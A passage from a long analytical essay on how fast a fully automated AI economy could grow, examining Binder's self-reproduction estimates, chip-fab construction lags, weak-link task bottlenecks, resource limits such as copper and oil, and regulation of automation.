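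Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The first step, from 0.68 to 0.88, is the most secure, because a factory without workers doesn't need facilities such as canteens. The evidence for the larger gains is weaker. Binder took his upper limits for cheaper equipment from an AI model's engineering estimates, which are not backed by measurements. The estimates he uses for how readily companies swap equipment for labour come from small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall of more than nine-tenths. Many of his machinery comparisons use inflation-adjusted sales, so he cannot be sure that a 1987 machine does the same job as its 2017 equivalent. He also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources for these methods. A doubling time of seven to nine months seems reasonable if full automation also removes the delays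 he expects it to, but four months depends on achieving several uncertain gains together.

People would still consume part of the output. If they consumed half of it, a self-reproduction rate of 1.28 would mean a doubling time of about 13 months.

Each better method raises the self-reproduction rate once, so the rate keeps rising only if the economy keeps finding new methods. Binder explores more advanced technology in a fourth part of his work, where solar power systems designed for fast copying could reproduce themselves in weeks. He does not model how quickly a growing economy would invent such systems.

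The old tables also show that better technology does not always speed up self-reproduction. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Seventy years of progress made workers far more productive, largely by giving each of them more and better equipment, and the equipment needed for each unit of output rose. Companies in a fully automated economy would have a strong incentive to direct research at saving equipment instead of labour, but the record of labour-saving research is a poor guide to how quickly they would succeed.

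## Whether chip factories would hold back everything else

Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double in well under two years, even with construction delays. A leading-edge fab can take longer than that to go from the decision to build it to full production, and the robots, data centres and factories in the chip production loop all need the chips it makes. Fabs could therefore slow the whole economy even if they made up only a small part of it.

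### How a lag slows reinvestment

Suppose each unit of equipment makes r units of new equipment a year, and new equipment starts work T years after the economy commits resources to it. If the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, the equipment that starts work today came from the output of T years ago:

dK/dt = r × K(t − T)

In an economy growing steadily at rate g, K was smaller T years ago by a factor of e^(−gT). Dividing both sides by K gives:

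g = r × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a lag does more harm when the economy grows faster. The table gives solutions for r = 0.8, which is close to Binder's rate for plants running around the clock, and for r = 1.6.

| Lag | Growth rate if r is 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if r is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 1.19 |
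| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 31 months | 0.37 |

A three-month lag slows growth only slightly. With a two-year lag, the equipment starting work today comes from an economy less than half the present size, and growth falls by more than half. A longer lag also reduces the benefit of better production methods. Doubling r doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only 44% if the lag is two years. With a four-year lag, halving the lag raises growth slightly more than doubling r does.

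Two years is a reasonable figure for a fab, which allows for an average wait of one year during two years of construction and another year to reach a good yield. Four years would be realistic if the builders also had to wait for their suppliers to expand.

### Building more fabs, earlier

The equation assumes that all equipment has the same lag. If only a share x of it does, and the rest starts work at once, then:

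g = r / (1 − x + x × e^(gT))

The exponential multiplies x because today's spending on fabs has to match the size of the larger economy that will exist when they open. The next table again sets r at 0.8, so growth without any lag would be 0.80.

| Share of equipment with the lag | Growth rate with a 2-year lag | Growth rate with a 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
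| 100% | 0.38 | 0.27 |

If fabs make up 5% of all equipment and take two years to build, the economy's growth rate falls by only about an eighth. The loss stays this small because three fabs are under construction for every one in operation, which takes up about 17% of investment. If fabs take four years to build, eight or nine must be under construction for each one in operation, and they take up a third of investment. An economy can offset long construction times in this way as long as fabs remain a small share of its equipment and builders know years in advance how many chips will be needed.

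Cloud companies have done something similar with electricity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery that he had asked one of his customers' customers about power for data centres. The company answered that it had started working on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. A chipmaker has reason to advertise strong demand for its product, but the answer fits the equation. Power stations also take years to build, and they hold back a company less if it ordered them early enough.

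Building fabs in parallel does not shorten the wait for the first new ones to open. If a fab takes two years to build and the rest of the economy could double every year, demand for chips would quadruple before the first new fab opened. The economy would face one long delay at the start, but could then grow quickly if enough fabs had been started at once.

Many new chip factories could not all start at once today, because their suppliers would have to expand first. Suppose it takes one year to build the polishing equipment for EUV mirrors, another year to make the additional mirrors and lithography machines, and two years to build the fabs. The first large increase in chip output would then arrive after four years, however many fabs the economy paid for.

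The supply of skilled people also limits how many fabs can be built at once. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of them makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. (That is about what 30 trillion Nvidia H100 chips could do in a year, so the figure presumably includes gains from better software.) They still consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove this limit, since AI systems and robots could do the skilled work.

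Learning to make a new kind of chip is also hard to do in parallel. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that thousands of process steps interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand, so even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to see which defects appear. The essay's figure for ASML's output of EUV machines is several times too high, but its point about testing doesn't depend on that figure. The objection applies mainly to new designs, because a fab that copies a working process can start with the existing recipe.

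### The argument under Binder's series

A commenter on the first part of *The AI industrial explosion* suggested that leading-edge chips could be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's equipment. Doubling chip production every year with current technology seemed difficult to the commenter because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The commenter did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial expansion, but thought that chips might become the bottleneck, if not at the first doubling, then after about four.

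Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of an automated economy's equipment to hold back the rest, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He calculated how fast an economy could grow if it had the right equipment for growing, which he distinguished from how fast today's economy could grow with the equipment it has.

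His figures support the claim that chips are a small share of the value of equipment and buildings. Semiconductors make up about 49% of data-centre equipment by value, so if a $425,000 server does the thinking of 130 workers, that is roughly $1,600 of chips per worker. The $34 trillion of equipment and buildings in his model, divided among 180 million American workers, is about $190,000 each, so data-centre chips are less than 1% of the total.

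A small share of the cost shows that expanding chip production would be affordable, but not that it would be quick. If chip output grew by only 15% a year, as in South Korea's plan for memory chips, the number of working robots could not grow much faster for long unless each robot came to need fewer chips.

So Binder's reply works for an economy that has already been expanding its fabs for several years, and the commenter's doubt applies mainly to the years before that. Binder said he would look at the transition in the next part of his series, and his results made him doubt that chips would be a bottleneck then. But he conceded that he had not investigated this in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector of his model.

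### What a larger sector could hide

In Binder's 71-industry model of the transition, chip fabs share a category with plants that assemble computers and other electronics. If the category doubles within a year, the model cannot show that assembly plants grew quickly while fabs did not. Binder said this would be easy to fix and added it to his to-do list.

The self-reproduction rate has a similar weakness, because Binder assumes fabs need the average equipment of a broader electronics group, which probably understates their needs. In the model's fastest-growing economy, all electronics plants produce 6.4% of output, and we can assume they hold about the same share of equipment. If every one of them were a fab and needed three times as much equipment as Binder assumes, total equipment would rise by about 13%, and the growth rate with plants running around the clock would fall from 0.79 to about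 0.70. This error alone seems too small to change his conclusion.

Another error works in the opposite direction. Binder treats the whole market price of an AI server as labour, materials and equipment. This overstates the real resources that go into a server, because the price includes large profits for the companies that design and make its chips.

The age and origin of the data are harder to correct for. The tables describe American production in 2017, before chipmakers began using EUV machines for volume production around 2019. Binder also treats the economy as closed, so the model assumes that American machinery makers could produce a Dutch lithography machine by their usual methods. His comparison of 18 rich countries does not resolve these problems, because it leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's advanced chips.

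Another weakness of the first version was that it gave every building the same lag, whether it was a warehouse or a fab. But even with average lags of two years for all buildings and six months for all other equipment, *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half. Fabs would need much longer lags than these, or a much larger share of the economy, to bring growth down to ordinary rates by themselves.

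In his later estimates, Binder sets lags industry by industry and treats chips separately. He assumes AI could cut the production time of a leading-edge wafer from 90 days to about 30. Fabs are among 19 industries with an extra delay for commissioning, the period between finishing a plant and getting useful output from it. He assumes AI could also cut this delay to about a third, though he notes that physical limits such as the yield curve would remain. The robot and computing industries have no extra delay. With these changes the growth rate is 0.68, compared with 0.63 for similar average delays in the simpler version, so treating fabs separately hardly changes the result.

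Cutting the time a wafer spends in the fab from 90 days to 30 is ambitious. Wafers spend part of those 90 days waiting for a free machine. A fab can shorten the wait by keeping spare machines, but that means buying more equipment for the same output. The time in the fab is not very expensive, though. At a growth rate of 0.8, spending 90 days there raises the effective cost of a chip by about 22%, compared with 7% for 30 days.

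The more important assumption is that customers do not have to queue for equipment. Binder counts the time needed to make the equipment but leaves out the order backlog. This is right for steady growth, where suppliers have expanded along with their customers and there is no reason for a long queue. In the early years, however, the queue could be the longest delay, as the memory shortage already shows. Binder's lags are therefore suitable for estimating how fast the economy could eventually grow, but not for estimating when chip production would begin to double every year.

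### Using older kinds of chip

Another commenter asked whether the concern applied to leading-edge chips or to all chips, since EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly while production of older chips might not be. The loss from switching to older chips depends on how much worse they are.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is a useful comparison because TSMC made it without EUV machines. At the same precision, it does about a third as many operations a second as the H100 and uses a little over half as much power. To do the same computing, an economy using A100s would therefore need about three times as many processors as one using H100s and about 1.8 times as much electricity. That would be expensive, but far from prohibitive if computing started out as a small share of all equipment. The penalty would be larger for an economy that could otherwise have had processors newer than the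 H100, which outperform the A100 by more.

Making older designs would also shorten some delays, because more companies make the lithography machines they need and manufacturers have already spent years improving their yields. But a new fab for older chips takes about as long to build as many newer fabs. AI processors of any age also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so producing more A100s would not by itself relieve an HBM shortage. Using older chips would mainly avoid the limit on the supply of EUV machines, but it would require building more of nearly everything else.

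### If each worker needs more compute

All these estimates depend on how much compute an AI worker needs. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a plausible range spanning four powers of ten. If that range extends equally far in both directions, its upper end is 100 times the central estimate. Binder regards the central estimate as a loose upper bound on the compute an AI worker should physically require, since AI already does many tasks with less computation than a brain. But the first systems able to do every job might be much less efficient than physics allows.

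The table shows what it would take to replace the American workforce of 180 million. It assumes that a large fab processes 20,000 wafers a month and that each wafer yields about 40 working H100s, based on the simple yield formula and ignoring chips lost at the edge.

| Compute per worker, compared with Binder's central estimate | Computing cost per worker, per year | H100 chips for the whole workforce | Fabs needed to make them in one year | Average power for the servers |
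|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | 11 million | 1 | 17 gigawatts |
| 10 | $11,000 | 110 million | 12 | 170 gigawatts |
| 100 | $110,000 | 1.1 billion | 120 | 1,700 gigawatts |
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | 11 billion | 1,200 | 17,000 gigawatts |

The yearly cost is based on Binder's rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100. The fab numbers cover only processors, so memory would require more fabs.

In the first row, one large fab could make the processors for the whole American workforce in about a year. Even with A100s, four fabs would be enough. Chips seem unlikely to hold back the economy for long in this case. Four further doublings would multiply the requirement by 16, but the economy would by then also have 16 times as many builders.

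If the economy needed ten times the compute, chips would be a serious constraint, but growth could still be fast. *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.46 if computing and robots both cost ten times as much and plants run around the clock, compared with 0.79 at central costs. The rate would be higher if only computing cost more. The early years would be harder, because the economy would need a dozen large fabs for processors alone and about a third of the 500 gigawatts or so that the United States now generates on average. Using older chips would be much less attractive, because with A100s the same workforce would need nearly 40 fabs and about 300 gigawatts.

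At 100 times the central estimate, the computing for one worker would cost $110,000 a year, more than the $70,000 that Binder takes as a typical wage. The computing would cost the same as the wage at about 65 times the estimate. Above that level, AI could perhaps do every job but not at a competitive cost, so the economy would not meet the definition of full automation. Firms would use AI for the best-paid work, or for work that needs less computation, and employ people for the rest. At 1,000 times the estimate, an AI worker would cost 15 times as much as a person, and servers for the American workforce would use more than 30 times the country's current electricity supply.

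We can extend Binder's results to estimate how quickly an economy would double if it tried to grow this way regardless. In his around-the-clock figures, the doubling time is about 0.82 years with free labour, and each multiple of the central cost of robots and computing adds roughly 0.07 years. If this pattern held at 1,000 times the central cost, far beyond the range he tested, the doubling time would be about 70 years. If computing accounted for half the effect, raising its cost alone by the same factor would still give a doubling time of about 35 years, a slower rate of growth than the world economy's today.

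In his reply to the commenter, djbinder accepted that needing 1,000 times as much compute could be a strong drag on growth, but he expected the drag to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. The price of an AI worker's computation would have to fall about 15-fold to bring the worker's cost down to the typical wage. That would take around seven years if chips kept improving by 49% a year and nothing else changed. It would take about one year if the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling 13-fold a year.

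Binder's optimism therefore depends mostly on better software. If the faster trend did not apply to the first system able to do every job, it could be many years before such a system was cheap enough to staff a fab, and human workers would still have to build much of the additional chip capacity.

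## Tasks, resources and rules that could stop the acceleration

A high price for the first AI workers would delay the chip production loop but not change its eventual speed. Other obstacles could slow it permanently, and some could end the acceleration after a few years of fast growth. The effect of a scarce input depends largely on whether it is expensive or fixed in supply, and on how easily something else can replace it.

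### When people must still do some tasks

A data centre full of working chips is useless if nobody connects it to the grid. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production as a collection of tasks and asked what happens when machines take over most but not all of them. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, those left to people become bottlenecks, and the scarcest one limits output however much the machines do. The three economists also noted that growth could still explode if machines took over every task in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti develop this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and call the bottlenecks weak links.

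The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines do 95% of tasks and a fixed number of people do the other 5%. Output is:

Y = (0.95 × M^ρ + 0.05 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

M is the amount of work machines do on each of their tasks, and H is the amount people do on each of theirs. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. As M grows without limit, M^(−1) approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.05, so adding machines can raise output at most 20-fold. If the elasticity is 0.8, ρ is −0.25, and the limit is 1/0.05⁴, or 160,000-fold.

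A hundredfold increase in machine work raises output 17-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, which is most of the way to the limit. If the elasticity is 0.8, output rises 66-fold, and adding more machines would still increase it considerably.

These limits assume that people who lose their jobs to machines do nothing else. Binder replies that they could move to the tasks machines cannot do. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects that by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks too. The 20-fold figure holds even if no task can replace another, because 20 times as many people would be doing each remaining task, so its match with the limit for an elasticity of 0.5 is a coincidence.

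| Elasticity between tasks | Highest output if displaced workers stay idle | Highest output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.8 | 160,000-fold | 3.2 million-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens if workers move to the tasks that haven't been automated. They calculate that if people kept 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, automating the rest would raise output 100-fold. Even a one-off increase of that size would probably cause explosive growth for a time, unless it took much longer than a decade.

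Binder's reply is convincing for tasks that most people could learn quickly, but an accountant replaced by AI could not soon be aligning the mirrors of a lithography machine. Which tasks machines cannot do also matters. Binder points out that machines could copy factories even if they could not replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A single task that machines could not do at ASML or Zeiss would be a bigger problem for the chip production loop than hundreds in hospitals.

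An economy that doubles every year would reach a 20-fold limit in a little over four years. If machines never learned the last tasks, growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks.

### How quickly machines take over the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation has removed weak links and project the process forward. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They asked ChatGPT to judge how automated long lists of tasks were in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth between those years would not have happened if no further tasks had switched to machines after 1950, even with machines and people improving as they did.

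The projections assume either that machines continue to improve as they have in American business generally or that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
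| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Long run, if machines do every task | Explosive, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Long run, if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Long run, if people always do a few tasks | Falls towards 0.5% a year | Falls towards 0.5% a year |

At the slower rate of improvement, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19% in January 2026, and the March version of their paper still warns that the numbers may change. The long-run growth rate of 19% is especially fragile because it depends on a measure of increasing returns, which equals 0.95 in this projection. At 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth would explode.

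Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Automating the last few tasks can raise output far more than automating the first few. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and unlimited machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% a year when people still do half the tasks, and by 125% in the year when their share falls from 3% to 2%. Slow growth during most of the process is therefore weak evidence about growth at the end. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same pattern to argue that even gradual automation would probably lead to explosive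 growth eventually.

They concede that automation could be slow enough to prevent the acceleration. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year. But they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation.

Part of the disagreement comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti point out that those studies measure something different, because when wages rise, firms can also switch whole tasks from people to machines. This makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so Erdil and Besiroglu's range is probably too high for tasks.

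The larger disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives 13% as Jones's fastest growth rate for 2040, presumably from a newer version of the paper. Both of Jones and Tonetti's projections extrapolate from past rates of improvement, so neither describes a sudden arrival of AI that could learn any task. Once machines do everything, their model produces the same explosive growth that its critics predict. Weak links therefore delay the acceleration, possibly by decades, and prevent it only if some essential tasks are never automated.

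### If physical work is the hard part

Physical tasks may be the last that machines take over. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines need relatively little computation to reason but a great deal to see, move and handle objects, which people do without effort. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, builds this difference into a growth model. In its numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, ten million times as many as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computing capacity in the example grows by 22% a year, so machines can take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

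These dates are not a useful forecast. The preprint's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations a second, but the example uses 10²² operations a year, about 30 million times less. The example also covers the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers.

If physical work required 10²¹ operations an hour, a robot would need about 280 times as much computation as in Binder's central estimate, which would cost more than four times a typical wage. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall to the level of the wage in about four years. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the computing needed for physical work would delay the loop by only a few years. Developing reliable robot hands and control software could take longer.

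Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. If cognitive and physical work have equal exponents and an elasticity of 1, output grows about half as fast as computing capacity, and workers continue to earn half of all income. The bottleneck would then slow growth without stopping it. With an elasticity below 1, growth would eventually stop.

### If people have to supervise the machines

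Companies may not let AI do everything it can. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people might have to check AI systems' work or make the important decisions if the systems do not reliably follow their owners' intentions. In one case they consider, people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is one-third. By their formula, unlimited AI would then raise output only eightfold, even if displaced workers moved to the tasks people keep. If that increase took more than about eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

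They consider both numbers unfavourable, but grant that the need for supervision makes it more plausible that people would keep a quarter of tasks. That need would last only until developers made AI reliable enough, though nobody knows how long that would take.

### How a fixed resource lowers the returns to copying

An economy could automate every task and still run short of land, energy or ore. A resource that investment cannot expand lowers β, the returns to copying machines, by its share of income. With a return on research of 0.32, growth accelerates only while β is above 0.68. A resource with a 5% share lowers β from 1 to 0.95, so growth still accelerates.

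That share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource is 1. If the elasticity is lower, the resource's share of income grows as the resource becomes scarcer, and β falls. The table assumes an initial share of 5%, an elasticity of 0.5 and constant technology.

| Machines, compared with the start | Output | Resource's share of income | β |
|---|---|---|---|
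| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 17 | 84% | 0.16 |

In this example, acceleration ends when the economy has nine times as many machines, after just over three doublings. Growth would continue for a while, but each further doubling would take longer unless research found ways to use less of the resource. If little else can replace it, a resource that accounts for 5% of income today could become the main limit within a few years of full automation.

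Erdil and Besiroglu look for inputs that might behave like this. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold. Even if output could grow only as fast as built-up land, it could grow by 30% a year for 16 years. By their figures, sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy as people now use. These estimates rule out an early absolute limit, but the land calculation assumes that people would allow construction on nearly all habitable land, including farms and forests.

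Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since farming began, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing in response to higher output. From this, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up a further tenfold. This estimate is based on a single event, so it is weak, and they lower it considerably because they find no specific resource that seems likely to run short before then.

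### Copper, oil and electricity

*The AI industrial explosion* examines individual resources, including copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. Miners use the best ores first, and the copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the amount of rock to dig and crush, so mines need roughly twice as much equipment per tonne of copper.

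The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more equipment producers would need per tonne of metal or unit of fuel as the economy grew, assuming no substitutes or better technology.

| Resource | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times today's equipment | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for motor magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
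| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | About 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | About 2 | Impossible | Impossible |

Copper would slow growth only slightly because mining it accounts for so little of the economy's equipment. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the self-reproduction rate with plants running around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.75. The estimate becomes unreliable beyond a tenfold expansion. At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and transformers would be about 30% larger.

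Dysprosium is used in small quantities, but it matters for robots because it helps strong magnets withstand heat, which allows motors to be compact. Ferrite magnets are an alternative, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a robot using them would need bulkier joints.

Oil is the only resource on Binder's list that would stop an economy using current methods from growing. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Making today's buildings and equipment took roughly 500 billion barrels. Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way, and an economy five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Oil would run out after about two doublings, so further growth would need other sources of energy.

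Natural gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning them on this scale would cause severe climate damage. Binder therefore calculates growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from one source, using projected 2030 costs. These rates assume that plants run around the clock, and they leave out construction delays.

| Source of energy | Self-reproduction rate | Doubling time |
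|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, no depletion | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Wind, without storage | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Today's mix, oil and gas need five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Electrification slows growth but removes the limit set by oil, because an economy can build more solar panels and reactors. Solar could slow growth more than estimated, since four hours of batteries won't cover a long spell of cloudy weather and the calculation leaves out new transmission lines.

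Binder's headline results understate this effect. To allow for scarcer resources, he doubles the equipment for mining and fuel, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70 before construction delays. On the same basis, the rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar and batteries. Adding the delays he assumes elsewhere would lower these two rates to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, so the economy would double in about 19 to 21 months instead of 14. If people consumed half of net output, physical production would grow by about 22% to 25% a year, which is far faster than today but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

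### Rules against automation

Governments could hold back the loop by limiting AI training, the data AI learns from or the jobs it may do. Erdil and Besiroglu think limits on training are easier to enforce than they once were, because training the largest systems now requires huge data centres. A law that required a person to supervise AI in every court or hospital would create a weak link even where machines could do the work.

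Limits on training become harder to enforce as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that took 10²⁷ operations to train would take only 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ five years later.

That is between 13 and 100 times less, so a fixed legal limit would soon miss systems it had once covered. Governments would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres to keep the rule effective.

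This argument applies less well to the chip production loop. A company might hide a small training run, but not a fab that uses as much electricity as a town, or the robot factories and power stations around it. Slow permits are already one reason American fabs take longer to build than Taiwanese ones. Governments that wanted to slow an industrial expansion would have many chances to do so, though getting other governments to do the same would be harder.

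Binder argues that restraint would fail because of competition. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Even a country with 1% of world output, if it alone used the robots and doubled its output every year while the others did not grow, would match all of them combined in less than seven years.

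Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view by looking at history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery to protect its lead in manufacturing. Smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect but not useless.

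The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading when many people know how to use it. Advanced chipmaking is far more concentrated. A country that wanted to expand alone would have to buy lithography machines from ASML or take years to develop its own, so a few governments could delay it for longer than Britain delayed its rivals. Their ability to cause delay would shrink as more countries built complete supply chains.

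Governments already restrict some of the technology. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government also placed temporary export controls on the model, as Binder notes. Both measures limited who could obtain the technology, but neither stopped American companies from developing it. Rules like these can slow the acceleration in one country, but they also give that country a reason to build its own suppliers. Ending the acceleration everywhere would require nearly all industrial countries to keep an agreement for decades.

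### Whether people would want the output

People might also prefer work done by other people. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that this objection may underestimate AI that could flexibly replace workers across a wide range of tasks. Their answer is reasonable for steel or software, where few buyers care who did the work, but weaker for childcare, live music and other services where customers are partly paying for the person.

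Such preferences would barely slow the copying of factories, but they could hold down gross world product. If people spent half their income on human services that did not grow and half on goods whose output rose by 50% a year, total output would rise by at most 25% a year. The economy could then build machines very quickly without meeting the definition of explosive growth.

Demand for physical goods leaves a lot of room for growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in a little over three years, and one that doubled every two years in under seven. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things that few can afford now, such as custom-built houses, or on governments wanting more weapons. If neither happened, people would have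 less reason to reinvest, and growth would slow even though the machines could keep copying themselves.

### How the obstacles combine

Erdil and Besiroglu judge separately how likely each obstacle is to prevent growth of 30% a year. The middle column gives each obstacle's effect on the loop.

| Obstacle | Effect on the loop | Erdil and Besiroglu's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation of some tasks | Delay, or an end to acceleration if some tasks stay with people | Unlikely to block explosive growth |
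| AI that needs human supervision | Delay until AI becomes reliable | Unlikely |
| Fixed land, energy or other inputs | Lower speed, then an end to acceleration if substitutes are poor | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | End to acceleration, though copying can continue | Very unlikely |
| Regulation | Delay if local, an end to acceleration if global and lasting | Unlikely |
| Statistics that miss some of the growth | None, but measured growth is lower | Unlikely |

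Several unlikely obstacles can together pose a substantial risk. If each of the five marked "unlikely" had an independent one-in-five chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance of avoiding all five would be only 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the probabilities like this, because a low elasticity of substitution between tasks would make several obstacles worse at once. The obstacles would then tend to occur together, which raises the chance of avoiding them all.
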